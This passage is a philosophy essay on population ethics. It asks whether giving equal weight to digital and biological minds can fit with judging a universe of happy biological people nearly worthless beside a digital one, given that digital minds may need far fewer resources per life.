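# Valuing digital and biological beings equally when one kind needs far fewer resources

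## The question and the ideas it rests on

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that compares populations that differ in size and quality of life. Its standard examples involve humans and sometimes animals. In this century, some philosophers have added minds that run on computers, which raises a puzzle about valuing digital and biological beings equally when one kind needs far fewer resources.

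Suppose someone says that a happy digital person and an equally happy biological person matter equally, even though one has chips and the other has a brain. They then say that a universe full of happy biological people would be nearly worthless compared with a universe full of happy digital people. Many listeners will suspect that the second claim contradicts the first. Someone who made similar claims about two human nations would be asked to explain how both could be true.

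People do hold both views. The forum essay *Digital minds are most of what matters* argues that being made of silicon is no reason to discount the interests of beings who are happier and more virtuous than humans. It also calls all other welfare "a rounding error" compared with the welfare of the digital minds we should expect. Whether one person can consistently believe both things depends largely on what "happy", "equally", "full" and "worthless" mean, so we need to define those terms first.

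### Minds and their welfare

The *substrate* of a mind is the physical material it runs on. A *biological being* is a mind that runs on living tissue, as human and animal minds do, and a *digital being* is one that runs on computer hardware. Both a detailed simulation of a particular person's brain and an artificial mind with no human original would count as digital beings. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 researchers, forecasters and other specialists. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and the median respondent gave a 90% probability that such minds are possible in principle. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably leans towards people who already find the subject important.

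The puzzle assumes that the digital people in it are conscious. A reader who is sure that no computer could ever feel anything will think the digital universe contains no conscious beings, so the puzzle doesn't arise for them.

A being's *welfare* is how well its life goes for that being. The phrase "for that being" separates welfare from other kinds of value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is good but not good for the painting. Welfare can also be negative. Someone in terrible agony that will never end has a life worse for them than no life at all.

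We can ask how well off a being is at a moment or how well its whole life goes. On the simplest account, the welfare of a life is the sum of the welfare of its moments. Some philosophers disagree because they think a life that starts badly and improves is better than one that starts well and declines, even when the moments add up to the same amount. The difference between a moment and a life is especially important for digital beings because nothing ties them to a human lifespan. A program might feel as good as a contented human but run for only one afternoon. Its welfare would match the human's at each moment it ran but be far lower over its whole life. In the puzzle, the two people are equally happy in the sense that their whole lives contain the same amount of welfare.

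Philosophers also disagree about what welfare consists of. They usually sort the answers into three families, following a classification Derek Parfit published in 1984. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* criticizes this classification but accepts that it is now standard. Hedonists hold that welfare is the balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience. Desire theorists hold that it is the satisfaction of a person's preferences, even if the person never learns that they were satisfied. Objective list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, make a life better whether or not the person wants or enjoys them.

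These theories seldom disagree by much about people today, since pleasant lives also tend to contain friends and satisfied desires. They could disagree much more about designed minds. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) describes a population of digital minds with strong desires and few or no conscious experiences. A desire theorist could say these minds have a great deal of welfare, while a hedonist could say they have hardly any.

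Philosophers also disagree about whether one theory of welfare applies to all beings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most common position is invariabilism, which holds that a single theory covers every individual whose life can go well or badly, including non-human animals and perhaps AI systems. Its opponents allow one theory for humans and another for other creatures. If they are right, it is harder to say what "equally happy" means for two beings of different kinds.

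### Utilitarianism and the total view

Utilitarianism is the view that one ought always to promote overall welfare. The textbook chapter *Types of Utilitarianism* defines it by four claims. The value of outcomes is what ultimately matters (consequentialism). An outcome's value depends only on the welfare of the individuals in it (welfarism). A given amount of welfare is equally valuable no matter whose it is (impartiality). The value of an outcome is the sum of the values of the lives in it (aggregationism).

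The claim about the two people comes from impartiality. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick wrote that, from the point of view of the universe, the good of any one person is no more important than the good of any other. The chapter lists nationality, gender, place, time and species among the differences that utilitarians ignore. Substrate is not on the list, but adding it is a short step and gives the *equal-weight principle*: the same amount of welfare counts the same whatever the substrate of the being that has it. The principle does not imply that any two beings contribute equally to the value of the world, because a being with twice the welfare of another contributes twice as much, whether it is digital or biological.

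The claim about the two universes depends on adding up welfare. When the same people will exist whatever anyone does, utilitarians agree that the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of welfare. They disagree when a choice also determines how many people will exist. On the *total view*, the value of a population is still the sum of its members' welfare. An example in *Population Ethics*, a chapter of the same textbook, compares 100 people at welfare level 10 with 200 people at level 5, and on the total view the two populations are equally good. This view implies that creating a happy person improves the world even if nobody else benefits.

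Parfit called a version of this the Impersonal Total Principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* quotes his wording, in which the best outcome is the one with "the greatest quantity of whatever makes life worth living". The word "whatever" allows for any of the three theories of welfare, so a person can hold the total view without being a hedonist. They can also hold it without being a utilitarian, if they use it to rank outcomes but deny that anyone has a duty to bring about the best one.

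### Why resources matter

The ideas so far create a conflict between having happy biological people and having happy digital people only when energy and matter are limited. With unlimited resources, a civilisation could have as many of each as it liked. Otherwise, resources that support one being are unavailable to another. For example, electricity used to light a greenhouse cannot also run a data centre.

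Resources are limited even at the largest scale. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), a paper on why humans have seen no sign of alien civilisations, distinguishes two sorts of resource. Energy resources power computation. Matter resources store and process information, and a civilisation can convert them into energy if it has to. A civilisation can reach only a limited amount of either, because nothing travels faster than light and the expansion of space is speeding up. A signal that leaves Earth today will never reach a sufficiently distant galaxy.

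Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, defines the "affectable universe" as the region that actions on Earth can still influence. It is now a sphere with a radius of about 16.5 billion light years. It contains less than 5% of the galaxies astronomers can observe, and that share is constantly shrinking.

In *Universal Limits on Computation*, the physicists Krauss and Starkman (2004) asked how much energy a civilisation could collect in one place. They imagined machines that spread outwards at nearly the speed of light, turn the matter they meet into radiation and beam it back. The expansion of space reduces the beam's energy as it travels, and radiation sent from too far away never arrives. The civilisation could collect at most about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules.

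If thought is a kind of computation, a finite stock of energy limits how much thinking can be done. Sending a bit of information down a noisy channel takes a minimum amount of energy, which depends on the temperature, and in an accelerating universe nothing can be kept below a certain temperature without using energy. So the civilisation can process only a finite amount of information over its entire future. Krauss and Starkman add that we could derive an upper limit on the future of consciousness if we knew the minimum information processing a conscious being requires. Nobody knows that minimum. Their result and Ord's both assume that the universe's expansion will keep accelerating, as the standard cosmological model predicts. Ord describes that model as well supported but not settled.

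Given these limits, "a universe full of happy biological people" means one whose inhabitants use all the resources within reach. A universe full of happy digital people uses the same resources. The comparison therefore holds resources equal but leaves open how many people each universe contains.

### Where the question comes from

Philosophers came to this comparison gradually. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) treated the unused energy of uninhabited stars as a loss of worthwhile lives. He estimated that each second of delay in settling space loses about 10²⁹ lives if people run on computers, and over 10¹³ on the more cautious assumption that they are all biological. He did not rank the two kinds of life; his argument needed only that both numbers be enormous.

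Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, asked how much pleasure or pain a unit of energy could produce, rather than how many lives it could support. He used the name "hedonium" for hardware that produces the most pleasure per unit of energy. He concluded that if a civilisation devoted a substantial share of its resources to hedonium, or to hardware that produces the most pain, human and animal life would be "negligible" in a hedonistic utilitarian's total.

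*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) introduced the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving welfare from resources. It described several ways a digital mind could become one, such as having a lower cost of living or preferences that are very easy to satisfy. The same paper also proposed a principle of non-discrimination, under which two beings with the same functionality and conscious experience have the same moral status if they differ only in substrate.

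The comparison can also be made between humans and animals. In *Totalism, Animals, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, O'Brien introduces "Efficiency of Welfare Production" for animals and points out that the total view can rank a world of happy humans below a world of animals whose lives are only just worth living, if there are enough of the animals.

In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term future, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill asked which futures keep most of the value that humanity could achieve. They score futures on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1. They write that, for a total utilitarian, even a cosmically large future could score barely above zero if it is full of "the wrong kind of being". They do not specify there which kind they mean. Out of context, the phrase sounds dismissive of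 the beings themselves.

### The steps of the inference

The reasoning from equal people to a score near zero runs as follows.

1. A digital being and a biological being can be equally well off, in the sense that their lives contain the same amount of welfare.
2. The same amount of welfare counts the same whatever the substrate of the being that has it, so those two lives add equally to the value of the world.
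3. Giving a biological being a good life takes far more energy and matter than giving a digital being an equally good one.
4. A civilisation can reach only a finite stock of energy and matter, and what it spends on one being it cannot spend on another.
5. A civilisation that spends its whole stock on biological beings therefore supports far fewer beings than it could have supported by spending the same stock on digital ones.
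6. The value of a population is the sum of the welfare of everyone in it.
7. The universe full of biological beings therefore has far less value than the universe full of digital beings, and on a scale whose top is the best use of the whole stock, it scores close to zero.

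## Why equal beings can make unequal universes

The seven steps come down to one short calculation. Let R be the stock of resources, c the cost of supporting one being through one life, and w the welfare that each life contains. The stock supports R/c beings, so on the total view the value of the population is

(R/c) × w.

Now take two populations that use the same stock, one biological and one digital. Let b be the cost per biological being and d the cost per digital being. The biological total divided by the digital total is

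(R/b × w) ÷ (R/d × w) = d/b.

R cancels because both populations use the same stock of resources, and w cancels because everyone is equally well off. This leaves only the amount each biological being needs, b, and the amount each digital being needs, d. If we call b/d the *efficiency gap*, the value of the biological universe is the value of the digital universe divided by the efficiency gap.

The ratio is the same for a planet as for a galaxy because R cancels, and making everybody in both universes ten times happier doesn't change it because w cancels too. The formula does assume that the last being takes as many resources to support as the first, and that each civilisation uses its whole stock to support beings of one kind.

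Suppose a stock of resources can support either 10 billion biological people or 10 trillion digital people. Each life contains 100 units of welfare, on a scale where zero marks a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. Total welfare is then 1 trillion units in the biological population and 1,000 trillion in the digital one, so the biological total is a thousandth of the digital total. The efficiency gap of 1,000 is a round number chosen for convenience, and the real gap could be much smaller or larger.

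The result doesn't depend on the lives being exactly equal. If they differ, we multiply the ratio by the biological welfare level divided by the digital one. Doubling the welfare of each biological person to 200 raises the ratio to 0.002. For the two universes to have the same total welfare, each biological life would have to contain 100,000 units.

### Separating substrate from cost

The two universes differ in two ways, because one kind of person has a different substrate and needs a different amount of resources. We can vary these separately to find out which difference matters.

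| Case | Biological people | Digital people | Biological total | Digital total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same resources, digital people cheaper | 10¹⁰ | 10¹³ | 10¹² | 10¹⁵ | 0.001 |
| Same number of people | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹² | 10¹² | 1 |
| Same resources, biological people cheaper | 10¹³ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁵ | 10¹² | 1,000 |

When both universes hold ten billion people, they are equally valuable. The digital civilisation leaves 99.9% of its resources unused, but on the total view this adds no value. When biological people are the ones who need fewer resources, the ranking reverses, and anyone who called the biological universe nearly worthless must say the same of the digital one.

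Substrate therefore affects the ranking only through the resources each being needs. We can test whether someone who holds the puzzling pair of views is secretly biased towards machines by asking which universe they would prefer if happy living brains needed only a tenth of the energy that digital people need. An unbiased total utilitarian would then prefer the universe of living brains.

### Four claims that cannot all be true

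Many people would like to accept each of the following:

1. Equally well-off beings count equally, whatever their substrate.
2. The value of a population is the sum of the welfare in it.
3. Digital beings cost far less to support than equally well-off biological beings.
4. A universe full of happy biological beings is not nearly worthless beside a universe full of happy digital ones.

The calculation shows that the four claims cannot all be true, but any three can be true together. Someone who counts each unit of biological welfare a thousand times as heavily as a unit of digital welfare can reject only claim 1, provided that "sum" means a weighted sum. Someone who thinks that value depends on average welfare can reject only claim 2, because the average in both universes is 100. An engineer who expects conscious computers to need as much energy as people do can reject only claim 3. The utilitarians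 in the puzzle reject only claim 4.

We can know that we have to give up one claim without knowing which. Parfit (2004), in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, made this point about a different set of beliefs. Most people think that adding some extra people with good lives, though not as good as everyone else's, doesn't make the world worse. They think it would then be better to raise the worse-off group a lot by lowering the better-off group a little. But they also think the resulting world, which has twice as many people, all worse off than the original people were, is worse than the original world. These beliefs contradict each other. Parfit pointed out that we can't reject one just because it conflicts with the others, since the same is true of each. We need a reason to doubt it that would have some force even if we had never heard of the paradox.

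A reader who finds the low value of the biological universe absurd has a reason to doubt at least one of the claims, but the absurdity alone doesn't show that equal weight is the mistaken one. The biological universe may be worse only "in terms of total welfare" and better in other ways, such as its variety or its continuity with human history. But that view rejects claim 2, because it makes value depend on something besides the sum.

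### The charge of inconsistency

Even if two people of different kinds are equal, a world full of one kind can be worth more than a world full of the other because it can contain more people. Similarly, ten $20 notes are worth more than one $20 note, although each note has the same value. The simplest version of the charge, that if two people are equal then worlds full of their kinds must also be equal, leaves out the number of people in each world.

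A better version of the objection starts from the fact that biological beings such as humans need food, warmth, air and room because of the kind of thing they are, and can't choose to need less. If digital beings always need fewer resources, a total utilitarian will favour them whenever the two kinds compete for those resources. Similarly, an employer might say that he has nothing against women but refuse to hire anybody who may one day need maternity leave. His rule doesn't mention sex, yet it puts women at a disadvantage. Many legal systems call this indirect discrimination, and they don't accept the employer's sincere belief in equality as a defence. In the case of the two universes, the critic can say that the utilitarian also declares everyone equal and then sets a test that biological beings were always going to fail.

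The worth of a being is different from the worth of a use of resources. Here, the worth of a being means how much its welfare adds to the value of the world. The worth of a use of resources is how much value a given quantity of energy and matter yields when used that way, and whether that is a lot or a little depends on what else we could have done with it. Each biological person in the example adds 100 units, the same as each digital person. The biological universe compares badly because the same resources could have supported ten trillion digital people, each of whom matters as much as any of the ten billion biological people.

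The claim that the digital universe is better depends on the claim that digital and biological people count equally. Suppose someone prejudiced against digital people counts their welfare at a thousandth of its real amount. For this person, the two universes are equally good. The digital universe is better only when we give each of its inhabitants full weight. A critic who says the two claims conflict therefore has to explain how a conclusion can contradict a premise it depends on.

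Shulman and Bostrom rely on the same distinction when they imagine that the energy needed to sustain one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. That is 120 months of digital life for each month of human life. They call this a powerful argument for favouring the digital minds when resources are scarce. The argument does not require a month of digital life to matter more than a month of human life.

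Suppose that a digital person and a biological person are both about to die, that each would gain 50 more units of welfare if rescued, and that we can save only one. Saving either takes the same resources now and leaves the same resources for everybody else later. Someone who accepts equal weight should be indifferent. It would be inconsistent for them to insist on saving the digital person because digital people are the ones who make the universe valuable. That confuses the value of a person with the value of a way of supporting people that uses few resources.

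The condition about later resources is essential. If the biological person will use a thousand times as much energy as the digital person, rescuing them could prevent many other people from living. A total utilitarian would then save the digital person while still giving both equal weight. Real rescues would usually be like this, so the principle would seldom produce a tie. I suspect this is why the charge still feels right to many people who have followed the arithmetic.

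The critic's comparison with the employer raises a real worry about fairness. The employer turns away existing women who have applied for the job, whereas neither population exists yet when we compare two possible universes. The two cases are much more alike once both kinds of being are alive and want the same energy. A theory that simply maximises the sum might then treat the beings that need more energy unfairly. That would be an objection to claim 2, but the two original views would still be consistent.

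### Sen's pleasure-wizard

Economists noticed long ago that giving everyone's welfare equal weight can lead to very unequal shares. Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, imagined dividing income between a disabled person and a "pleasure-wizard" who gets twice as much welfare from any given income. Each additional unit of income does either of them less good than the one before. To maximise total welfare, a utilitarian keeps moving income to the wizard until the last unit would do both of them the same amount of good.

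Suppose the disabled person's utility is the square root of their income, the wizard's is twice the square root of theirs, and there are 100 units of income to divide. The sum of their utilities is largest when the wizard gets 80 units and the disabled person gets 20, which gives them utilities of about 17.9 and 4.5. An equal split would give them about 14.1 and 7.1, a slightly smaller sum. Sen objected that the disabled person ends up "doubly worse off", because they get less utility from the same income and also receive less income.

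Sen's example concerns people who are worse off in total and also gain less from the next unit of income. But badly off people often gain more from additional income, and then utilitarians favour them. The objection has force as long as being worse off gives people some claim to additional income, even if not absolute priority, because the utilitarian sum gives that claim no weight.

This example resembles the two universes because in both, more resources go to those who turn them into welfare more efficiently, even though the theory gives everybody's welfare the same weight. It also helps to explain why the puzzle surprises people. "Equal weight to equal interests" could mean that the last unit of resources should do as much good for one person as for another, or that everyone should end up equally well off. If everybody turns income into welfare at the same rate, a single division achieves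 both. Sen showed that the two aims require different divisions when people differ in this respect, and doubted that equal weight requires us to care only about what the last unit does. Most of our moral habits come from dealing with other humans, whose needs are similar enough that we can often ignore the difference between the two aims, but we couldn't ignore it with digital people.

The example fits less well in two respects. First, the disabled person ends up with much lower welfare than the wizard, whereas every person in both universes has exactly 100 units, so the complaint that the inefficient person is badly off doesn't apply. Second, the universes are more extreme. The wizard benefits less and less from additional income, so the disabled person keeps a fifth of it. On the total view, however, the ten-trillionth digital person adds 100 units just as the first one did, so it never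 becomes better to support a biological person instead.

### The utility monster

The philosopher Robert Nozick published a more famous example in 1974, the utility monster. Whenever people sacrifice something for the monster, it gains more welfare than they lose. Utilitarianism then seems to demand that "we all be sacrificed in the monster's maw", as Nozick writes in a passage that Shulman and Bostrom quote.

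Parfit thought the utility monster was a poor objection to adding up welfare. For the sum to be greatest when the monster has all of humanity's resources, its life would have to be millions of times as much worth living as ours. Parfit argued that we can't imagine such a life even dimly, so we can't use it to test a moral principle. This may be too quick, since the monster gets resources because of how much it gains from the next unit, and a being could gain a great deal from each unit and still be miserable overall. But Parfit also described a monster that anyone can imagine, a vast population of people who have nothing in their lives but "muzak and potatoes". Each life is barely worth living, but there are so many that their total welfare exceeds that of ten billion wonderful lives.

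The digital universe resembles this second monster because its large total comes from the number of lives. But its inhabitants have much better lives, and each is as happy as anybody in the biological universe. The objection that the second monster replaces excellent lives with drab ones therefore doesn't apply to the digital universe. The digital universe is easier for a supporter of the total view to defend than either monster.

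The forum post *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* points out that super-beneficiaries are supposed to be efficient individuals, yet Shulman and Bostrom count rapid copying as one way for digital minds to become them. The post is right that a large population doesn't show that its members are efficient. Ants far outnumber elephants, but that alone doesn't show which animal gets more welfare from a kilogram of food. In the running example, however, each digital person needs a thousandth of the resources for the same 100 units. Each one is therefore a super-beneficiary on the original definition, and the larger population follows from that efficiency.

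In Nozick's example, people who are already alive are "sacrificed" to a monster that takes their resources and leaves them wretched or dead. This is the main difference from a comparison between two possible universes, which has no such victims. Nozick's objection would apply in full if somebody proposed replacing an existing civilisation of ten billion biological people with digital people.

### Health care budgets

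Health services regularly deal with unequal costs. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises on what the National Health Service in England should pay for, measures the benefit of a treatment in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). A year in full health counts as one QALY, and a year in poor health as less. *Fair Funding Decisions* (2024) explains that in theory a QALY has the same value whoever receives it. However, NICE usually turns down treatments that cost more than about £30,000 per QALY. *Expensive care?* (2018) applies this limit to intensive care. A treatment that is certain to save someone who would then live ten years in full health may cost up to £300,000 (10 × £30,000).

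Suppose that a hospital has £30 million and two groups of dying patients. Curing a patient costs £300,000 in one group and £300 in the other, and every cure gives ten healthy years. The money can save 100 people with the expensive disease or 100,000 with the cheap one, so spending it on the expensive disease produces a thousandth as much benefit. We would attribute this difference to the cost of treatment, and hardly anyone would infer that the patients with the expensive disease matter a thousandth as much.

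*Is Antiretroviral Therapy Cost-Effective in South Africa?* (2006) defends cost-effectiveness analysis against the charge that officials use it to deny treatment. The analysis only ranks possible uses of money and does not by itself imply that a programme should or should not be funded. If a treatment that obviously saves lives ranks too low to be funded, the paper attributes this to the small budget. Similarly, the biological universe ranks low because energy and matter are limited.

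Of the three cases, this one fits the puzzle best because the benefits are equal, the costs are unequal and the ranking follows the costs. But it also shows that people who accept equal weight often refuse to decide by the ranking alone. Ranking by cost-effectiveness puts common diseases ahead of rare ones because they cost less to treat per patient. According to *Social Preferences for Orphan Drugs* (2020), NICE asked a council of citizens in 2004 whether the health service should pay premium prices for drugs that treat very rare diseases. Most members thought such drugs deserved different treatment, but not for rarity alone. They cared more about whether the disease was severe or life-threatening and whether the drug improved the patient's health.

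Some officials would pay more for a QALY when the disease is rare. In *How policymakers value end-of-life treatments for rare and common diseases in China* (2025), health insurance decision makers were willing to pay 0.98 to 1.58 times China's income per person for one QALY at the end of life for common diseases, and 2.29 to 2.75 times for rare ones. NICE also allows a much higher cost per QALY for highly specialised treatments of rare diseases.

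People disagree about whether this is fair. *How to Value Orphan Drugs?* (2021) cites the principle that all patients should have an equal chance of treatment however rare their disease is, and warns that QALYs can disadvantage patients who are too ill to benefit much. *General public's understanding of rare diseases* (2023) reports the opposing view that it is inequitable to value a health gain more highly because the disease is rare. Both sides can agree that patients who are expensive to treat matter as much as anyone else. They disagree about whether the sum of benefits should decide who gets treated, so the corresponding dispute about the two universes would be about claim 2.

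A hospital that refuses to pay for a treatment leaves a particular patient to die, and that patient's family may reasonably demand an explanation. No such patient or family exists when a civilisation never creates biological people around some distant star. This difference weakens the parallel and makes the digital universe easier to defend than the hospital's ranking. It also weakens the case for choosing that universe, at least for people who think we have no duty to create happy people.

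### What "nearly worthless" means

The ratio of 0.001 compares two totals. Calling the biological universe "nearly worthless" makes a further claim, that it lies near the bottom of a scale. Forethought's scale sets extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1, and defines *relative value* precisely using gambles. To find a future's relative value, we compare getting that future for certain with a gamble between the best feasible future and extinction, and adjust the chance of the best future until the two options are equally good. That chance is the relative value. If a future is exactly as good as a 50–50 gamble, its relative value is 0.5 and the best feasible future is twice as good.

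For now, let the full digital universe be the best feasible future. The biological universe then has a relative value of 0.001, so getting it for certain is as good as a gamble with a 0.1% chance of the digital universe and a 99.9% chance of extinction. The gamble's expected total is 0.001 × 10¹⁵ + 0.999 × 0 = 10¹², which equals the total for the biological universe.

This step requires a way to rank gambles, which the total view doesn't provide because it only ranks populations. Total utilitarians usually rank gambles by the expected sum of welfare, as in the calculation above. A more cautious person could agree that larger sums are always better but rank gambles by the expected square root of the sum. For that person, the biological universe would be as good as a gamble with about a 3% chance of success.

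An example with money shows why the definition matters. A woman with a billion dollars has 0.1% of a trillion, but she isn't nearly penniless, and she would be foolish to swap her fortune for a 0.1% chance of a trillion and a 99.9% chance of nothing, because additional money does her less and less good. If "nearly worthless" expressed only a ratio, it would be a forgivable exaggeration when applied to the biological universe, as it would be for her fortune. On the total view combined with expected sums, the comparison with her fortune fails because additional lives never become less valuable. Someone who accepts the score of 0.001 therefore has to accept that a 0.1% chance of the digital universe, with nothing otherwise, is as good as the certainty of the biological one.

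Most people will find that hard to believe. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the Forethought essay, compares a paradise of a hundred billion free and wonderfully happy people with a gamble that has a 10% chance of the best possible future and a 90% chance of extinction within a few hundred years. It reports a strong intuition in favour of the paradise but concludes that the intuition is mistaken. The gamble between the two universes is even harder to accept, because its chance of success is a hundred times smaller. Forethought also notes that a person could rate a gamble as the better option and still think it very wrong to take such a risk on other people's behalf.

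The score also depends on what is at the top of the scale. Forethought expects the very best uses of resources to produce much more value per unit than almost any others. Perhaps some third kind of mind, also digital, could have a life worth 100 units while using a thousandth of the resources a digital person needs. The stock would then support 10¹⁶ of these minds, worth 10¹⁸ units in total. The score of the universe full of happy digital people would fall to 0.001, and that of the biological universe to 0.000001. A total utilitarian would now call the digital people's universe nearly worthless too, even though they would be exactly as happy as before.

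The biological universe can still be vast and happy. Forethought puts the number of stars within our reach at about 10²², and *Digital minds are most of what matters* gives a range of 10²¹ to 10²³. If each of 10²² stars had ten billion happy people living around it, there would be 10³² people, about 10²² times as many as are alive today. With the same efficiency gap of 1,000, a digital civilisation using the same resources would have 10³⁵. If that digital civilisation scores 1, the biological universe scores 0.001, and a single star with its ten billion happy people scores 10⁻²⁵. Most people who saw only these last two scores would call both outcomes nearly worthless, although the first is 10²² times as good as the second.

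## Whether a biological being could count for more

Someone defending the universe full of biological people can dispute the first of the four claims, that equally well-off beings count equally whatever their substrate. If biological welfare counted for enough more than digital welfare, ten billion biological people could be worth as much as ten trillion digital ones.

Bostrom (2001), in *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds*, put the opposite view bluntly: "Substrate is morally irrelevant." Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2014), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, gave it a more careful form, the Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination. Under this principle, two beings have equal moral status if they have "the same functionality and the same conscious experience" and differ only in substrate. A being, such as a human, has moral status if it counts morally in its own right,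 so that we have reasons to treat it well for its own sake.

The principle covers less than its name suggests. As *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* points out, someone who thinks that only neurons can produce consciousness can accept it and still deny that digital minds have any interests. It also applies only to minds that work and feel alike, such as a woman and a perfect simulation of her brain. The digital people in the puzzle are only assumed to have as much welfare as the biological ones, and they might have senses and emotions that no human has ever had. Bostrom and Yudkowsky acknowledge that their principle doesn't settle the questions such exotic minds raise.

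The equal-weight principle therefore needs a wider premise. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Garza propose that only psychological and social properties bear directly on moral status, and that a mind's underlying architecture matters only through its effects on those properties. This premise covers minds very unlike ours, but it doesn't establish equal weight. Two beings with the same welfare can have different psychologies, and that difference might affect how much their welfare counts.

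### Arguments for ignoring substrate

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) argues that a man would keep the same experiences if surgeons replaced all the neurons in his brain, one at a time, with silicon chips that responded to every signal exactly as the neurons had. Otherwise, his consciousness would have to either vanish suddenly or fade along the way. If it vanished suddenly, swapping a single neuron could switch a whole field of experience on and off, which would be unlike anything else we know of in nature. If it faded, halfway through the operation he might watch a basketball game and sincerely describe the players' bright red uniforms while seeing only a tepid pink. He would be reasoning perfectly well but would be wrong about almost everything he was experiencing. Chalmers finds both possibilities implausible but doesn't claim to have proved them impossible.

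Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, suggests how a man could lose consciousness as chips replace his neurons, without it switching off at a particular neuron or his experience fading to pink. Perhaps consciousness is a pattern of activity across a whole brain, and there is no sharp boundary between a brain with some chips in it and a machine with some neurons in it. Halfway through the replacement, it might then be indeterminate whether he still has his original vivid experience, though he definitely has no faded one. Mogensen calls the assumptions behind this reply plausible but controversial, and notes that some philosophers doubt that silicon could duplicate what neurons do.

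This dispute is about whether the man feels anything at the end. The puzzle assumes that he does, so the remaining question is whether his pain matters less. Suppose he has a toothache throughout the operation, and it feels exactly the same after every replacement. Someone who gives biological welfare a thousand times as much weight as digital welfare must say that the toothache has lost 99.9% of its importance by the time the surgeons finish. They can avoid an arbitrary threshold by saying that it lost a little importance with each neuron replaced. But they still have to explain why anyone should care less and less about an unchanging pain, and the vagueness of the word "brain" doesn't explain that.

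In *Digital People FAQ*, Karnofsky imagines a detailed digital copy of a person that touches a virtual stove, receives the signals of a burn, cries out and pulls its hand away. He argues that the copy would have as much reason as the original to believe it was conscious, and that we should care about digital people as much as about biological humans. The copy's testimony is weak evidence, since a copy that felt nothing would insist just as firmly that it was in pain. But if the pain is real, and an uploaded woman still remembers her childhood and misses her husband, it is hard to justify saying that her burns matter a thousandth as much as they did before she was uploaded.

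A sceptic can reply that we sympathise with her because of her human past, and that we wouldn't feel the same about a mind that programmers had designed from scratch. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's second principle addresses this case. It holds that two beings with the same functions and experience have the same moral status, even if they came into existence in different ways. They note that even opponents of human cloning generally accept that a cloned baby would have the same status as any other baby. The principle seems right to me, although it again covers only minds that closely resemble each other.

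The best-known argument against giving biological beings more weight compares substrate with skin colour. Bostrom and Yudkowsky hold that both are morally irrelevant for the same reason, though they allow that substrate can matter indirectly if it affects what a being can feel or do. The philosopher Bernard Williams rejected a similar comparison between racism and favouring our own species. In *The Human Prejudice*, he observes that racists who had to justify themselves seldom thought "he's black" was reason enough, so they made false claims about intelligence or morals. He thinks "it's a human being" is a sufficient reason by itself. When we hear that there are people in a burning building, we send help without asking how rational or self-aware they are. Williams adds that animals can't demand justifications from us, so the only question is how we should treat them, whereas a white man who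 thought this way about people of other races would already be prejudiced.

These points give much less support to favouring biological people over digital ones. Digital people could demand a justification and presumably find the flaws in ours. Williams himself thought that anyone who saw the arrival of intelligent aliens as just a question of how we should treat them would have seriously underestimated the problem. He also defended loyalty to human beings, not to living tissue, so an uploaded woman might still be one of us in his sense, while a biological creature from another planet would not.

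### Moral status in degrees

The arguments so far are against multiplying biological welfare by a large number just because it is biological. Others might favour biological beings because they think those beings have a higher moral status, or that it is permissible for humans to be loyal to their own kind. People can hold either view without thinking that being made of flesh is better than being made of silicon.

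Kagan, in *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, argues that animals count morally but count for less than people. He calls his opponents unitarians, because they think there is only one moral status and similar interests deserve equal weight whoever has them. He argues that the features that give a being moral standing come in degrees, so we should expect a being with more of them to count for more. Shulman and Bostrom describe status on this view as a multiplier on a being's interests. Kagan expects a workable morality to have about half a dozen levels at most, since people would make too many mistakes with more. He mentions a scale from 1 down to 0.1 as an illustration.

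A unitarian can also say that we should usually save a human before a bird because the human normally has more to lose. That reason no longer applies when both would lose the same amount of welfare, but Kagan can still favour the being with the higher status. His view therefore rejects the claim that equally well-off beings count equally. However, status depends on psychological capacities, so his view doesn't favour biological beings as such. He imagines a golden retriever that takes a "supervitamin" and starts to write poetry and discuss its plans for the summer. Though still a dog, it deserves the same status as we do. A digital person with human capacities would deserve that status too.

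Graded status helps the biological universe only if the digital beings have simpler minds. Suppose they are as happy over their lives as the humans, but have a moral status of 0.1 where humans have 1. The digital total falls from 1,000 trillion to 100 trillion, and the ratio of the biological total to the digital one rises from 0.001 to 0.01.

The ratio could also fall. Kagan accepts that there could be beings with a higher status than ours, and Shulman and Bostrom call a being with superhuman moral status a "super-patient". A super-patient need not be a super-beneficiary, because its welfare counts for more regardless of how much it has. If each digital person had ten times the status of a human, the ratio would drop to 0.0001.

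Some philosophers reject super-patients because they think humans already have a full moral status that nothing can exceed. Others doubt that status comes in degrees, and *All Animals Are Equal, But Some More Than Others?* (2020), a review of Kagan's book, concludes that it may not. Neither view gives humans an advantage over digital people with similar minds. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that an AI system without feelings could in principle be a person, on an account of personhood taken from the political philosopher John Rawls, if it had the capacities for a sense of justice and a conception of the good. Someone who bases status on capacities like these may therefore respect digital beings that a hedonist would not count.

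### Loyalty to humanity

Williams thought that humans are "more important to us", but not from the point of view of the universe, because he didn't think the universe had a point of view. He would therefore have objected to the attempt to rank the two universes impartially, and had no reason to propose a weight for biological welfare.

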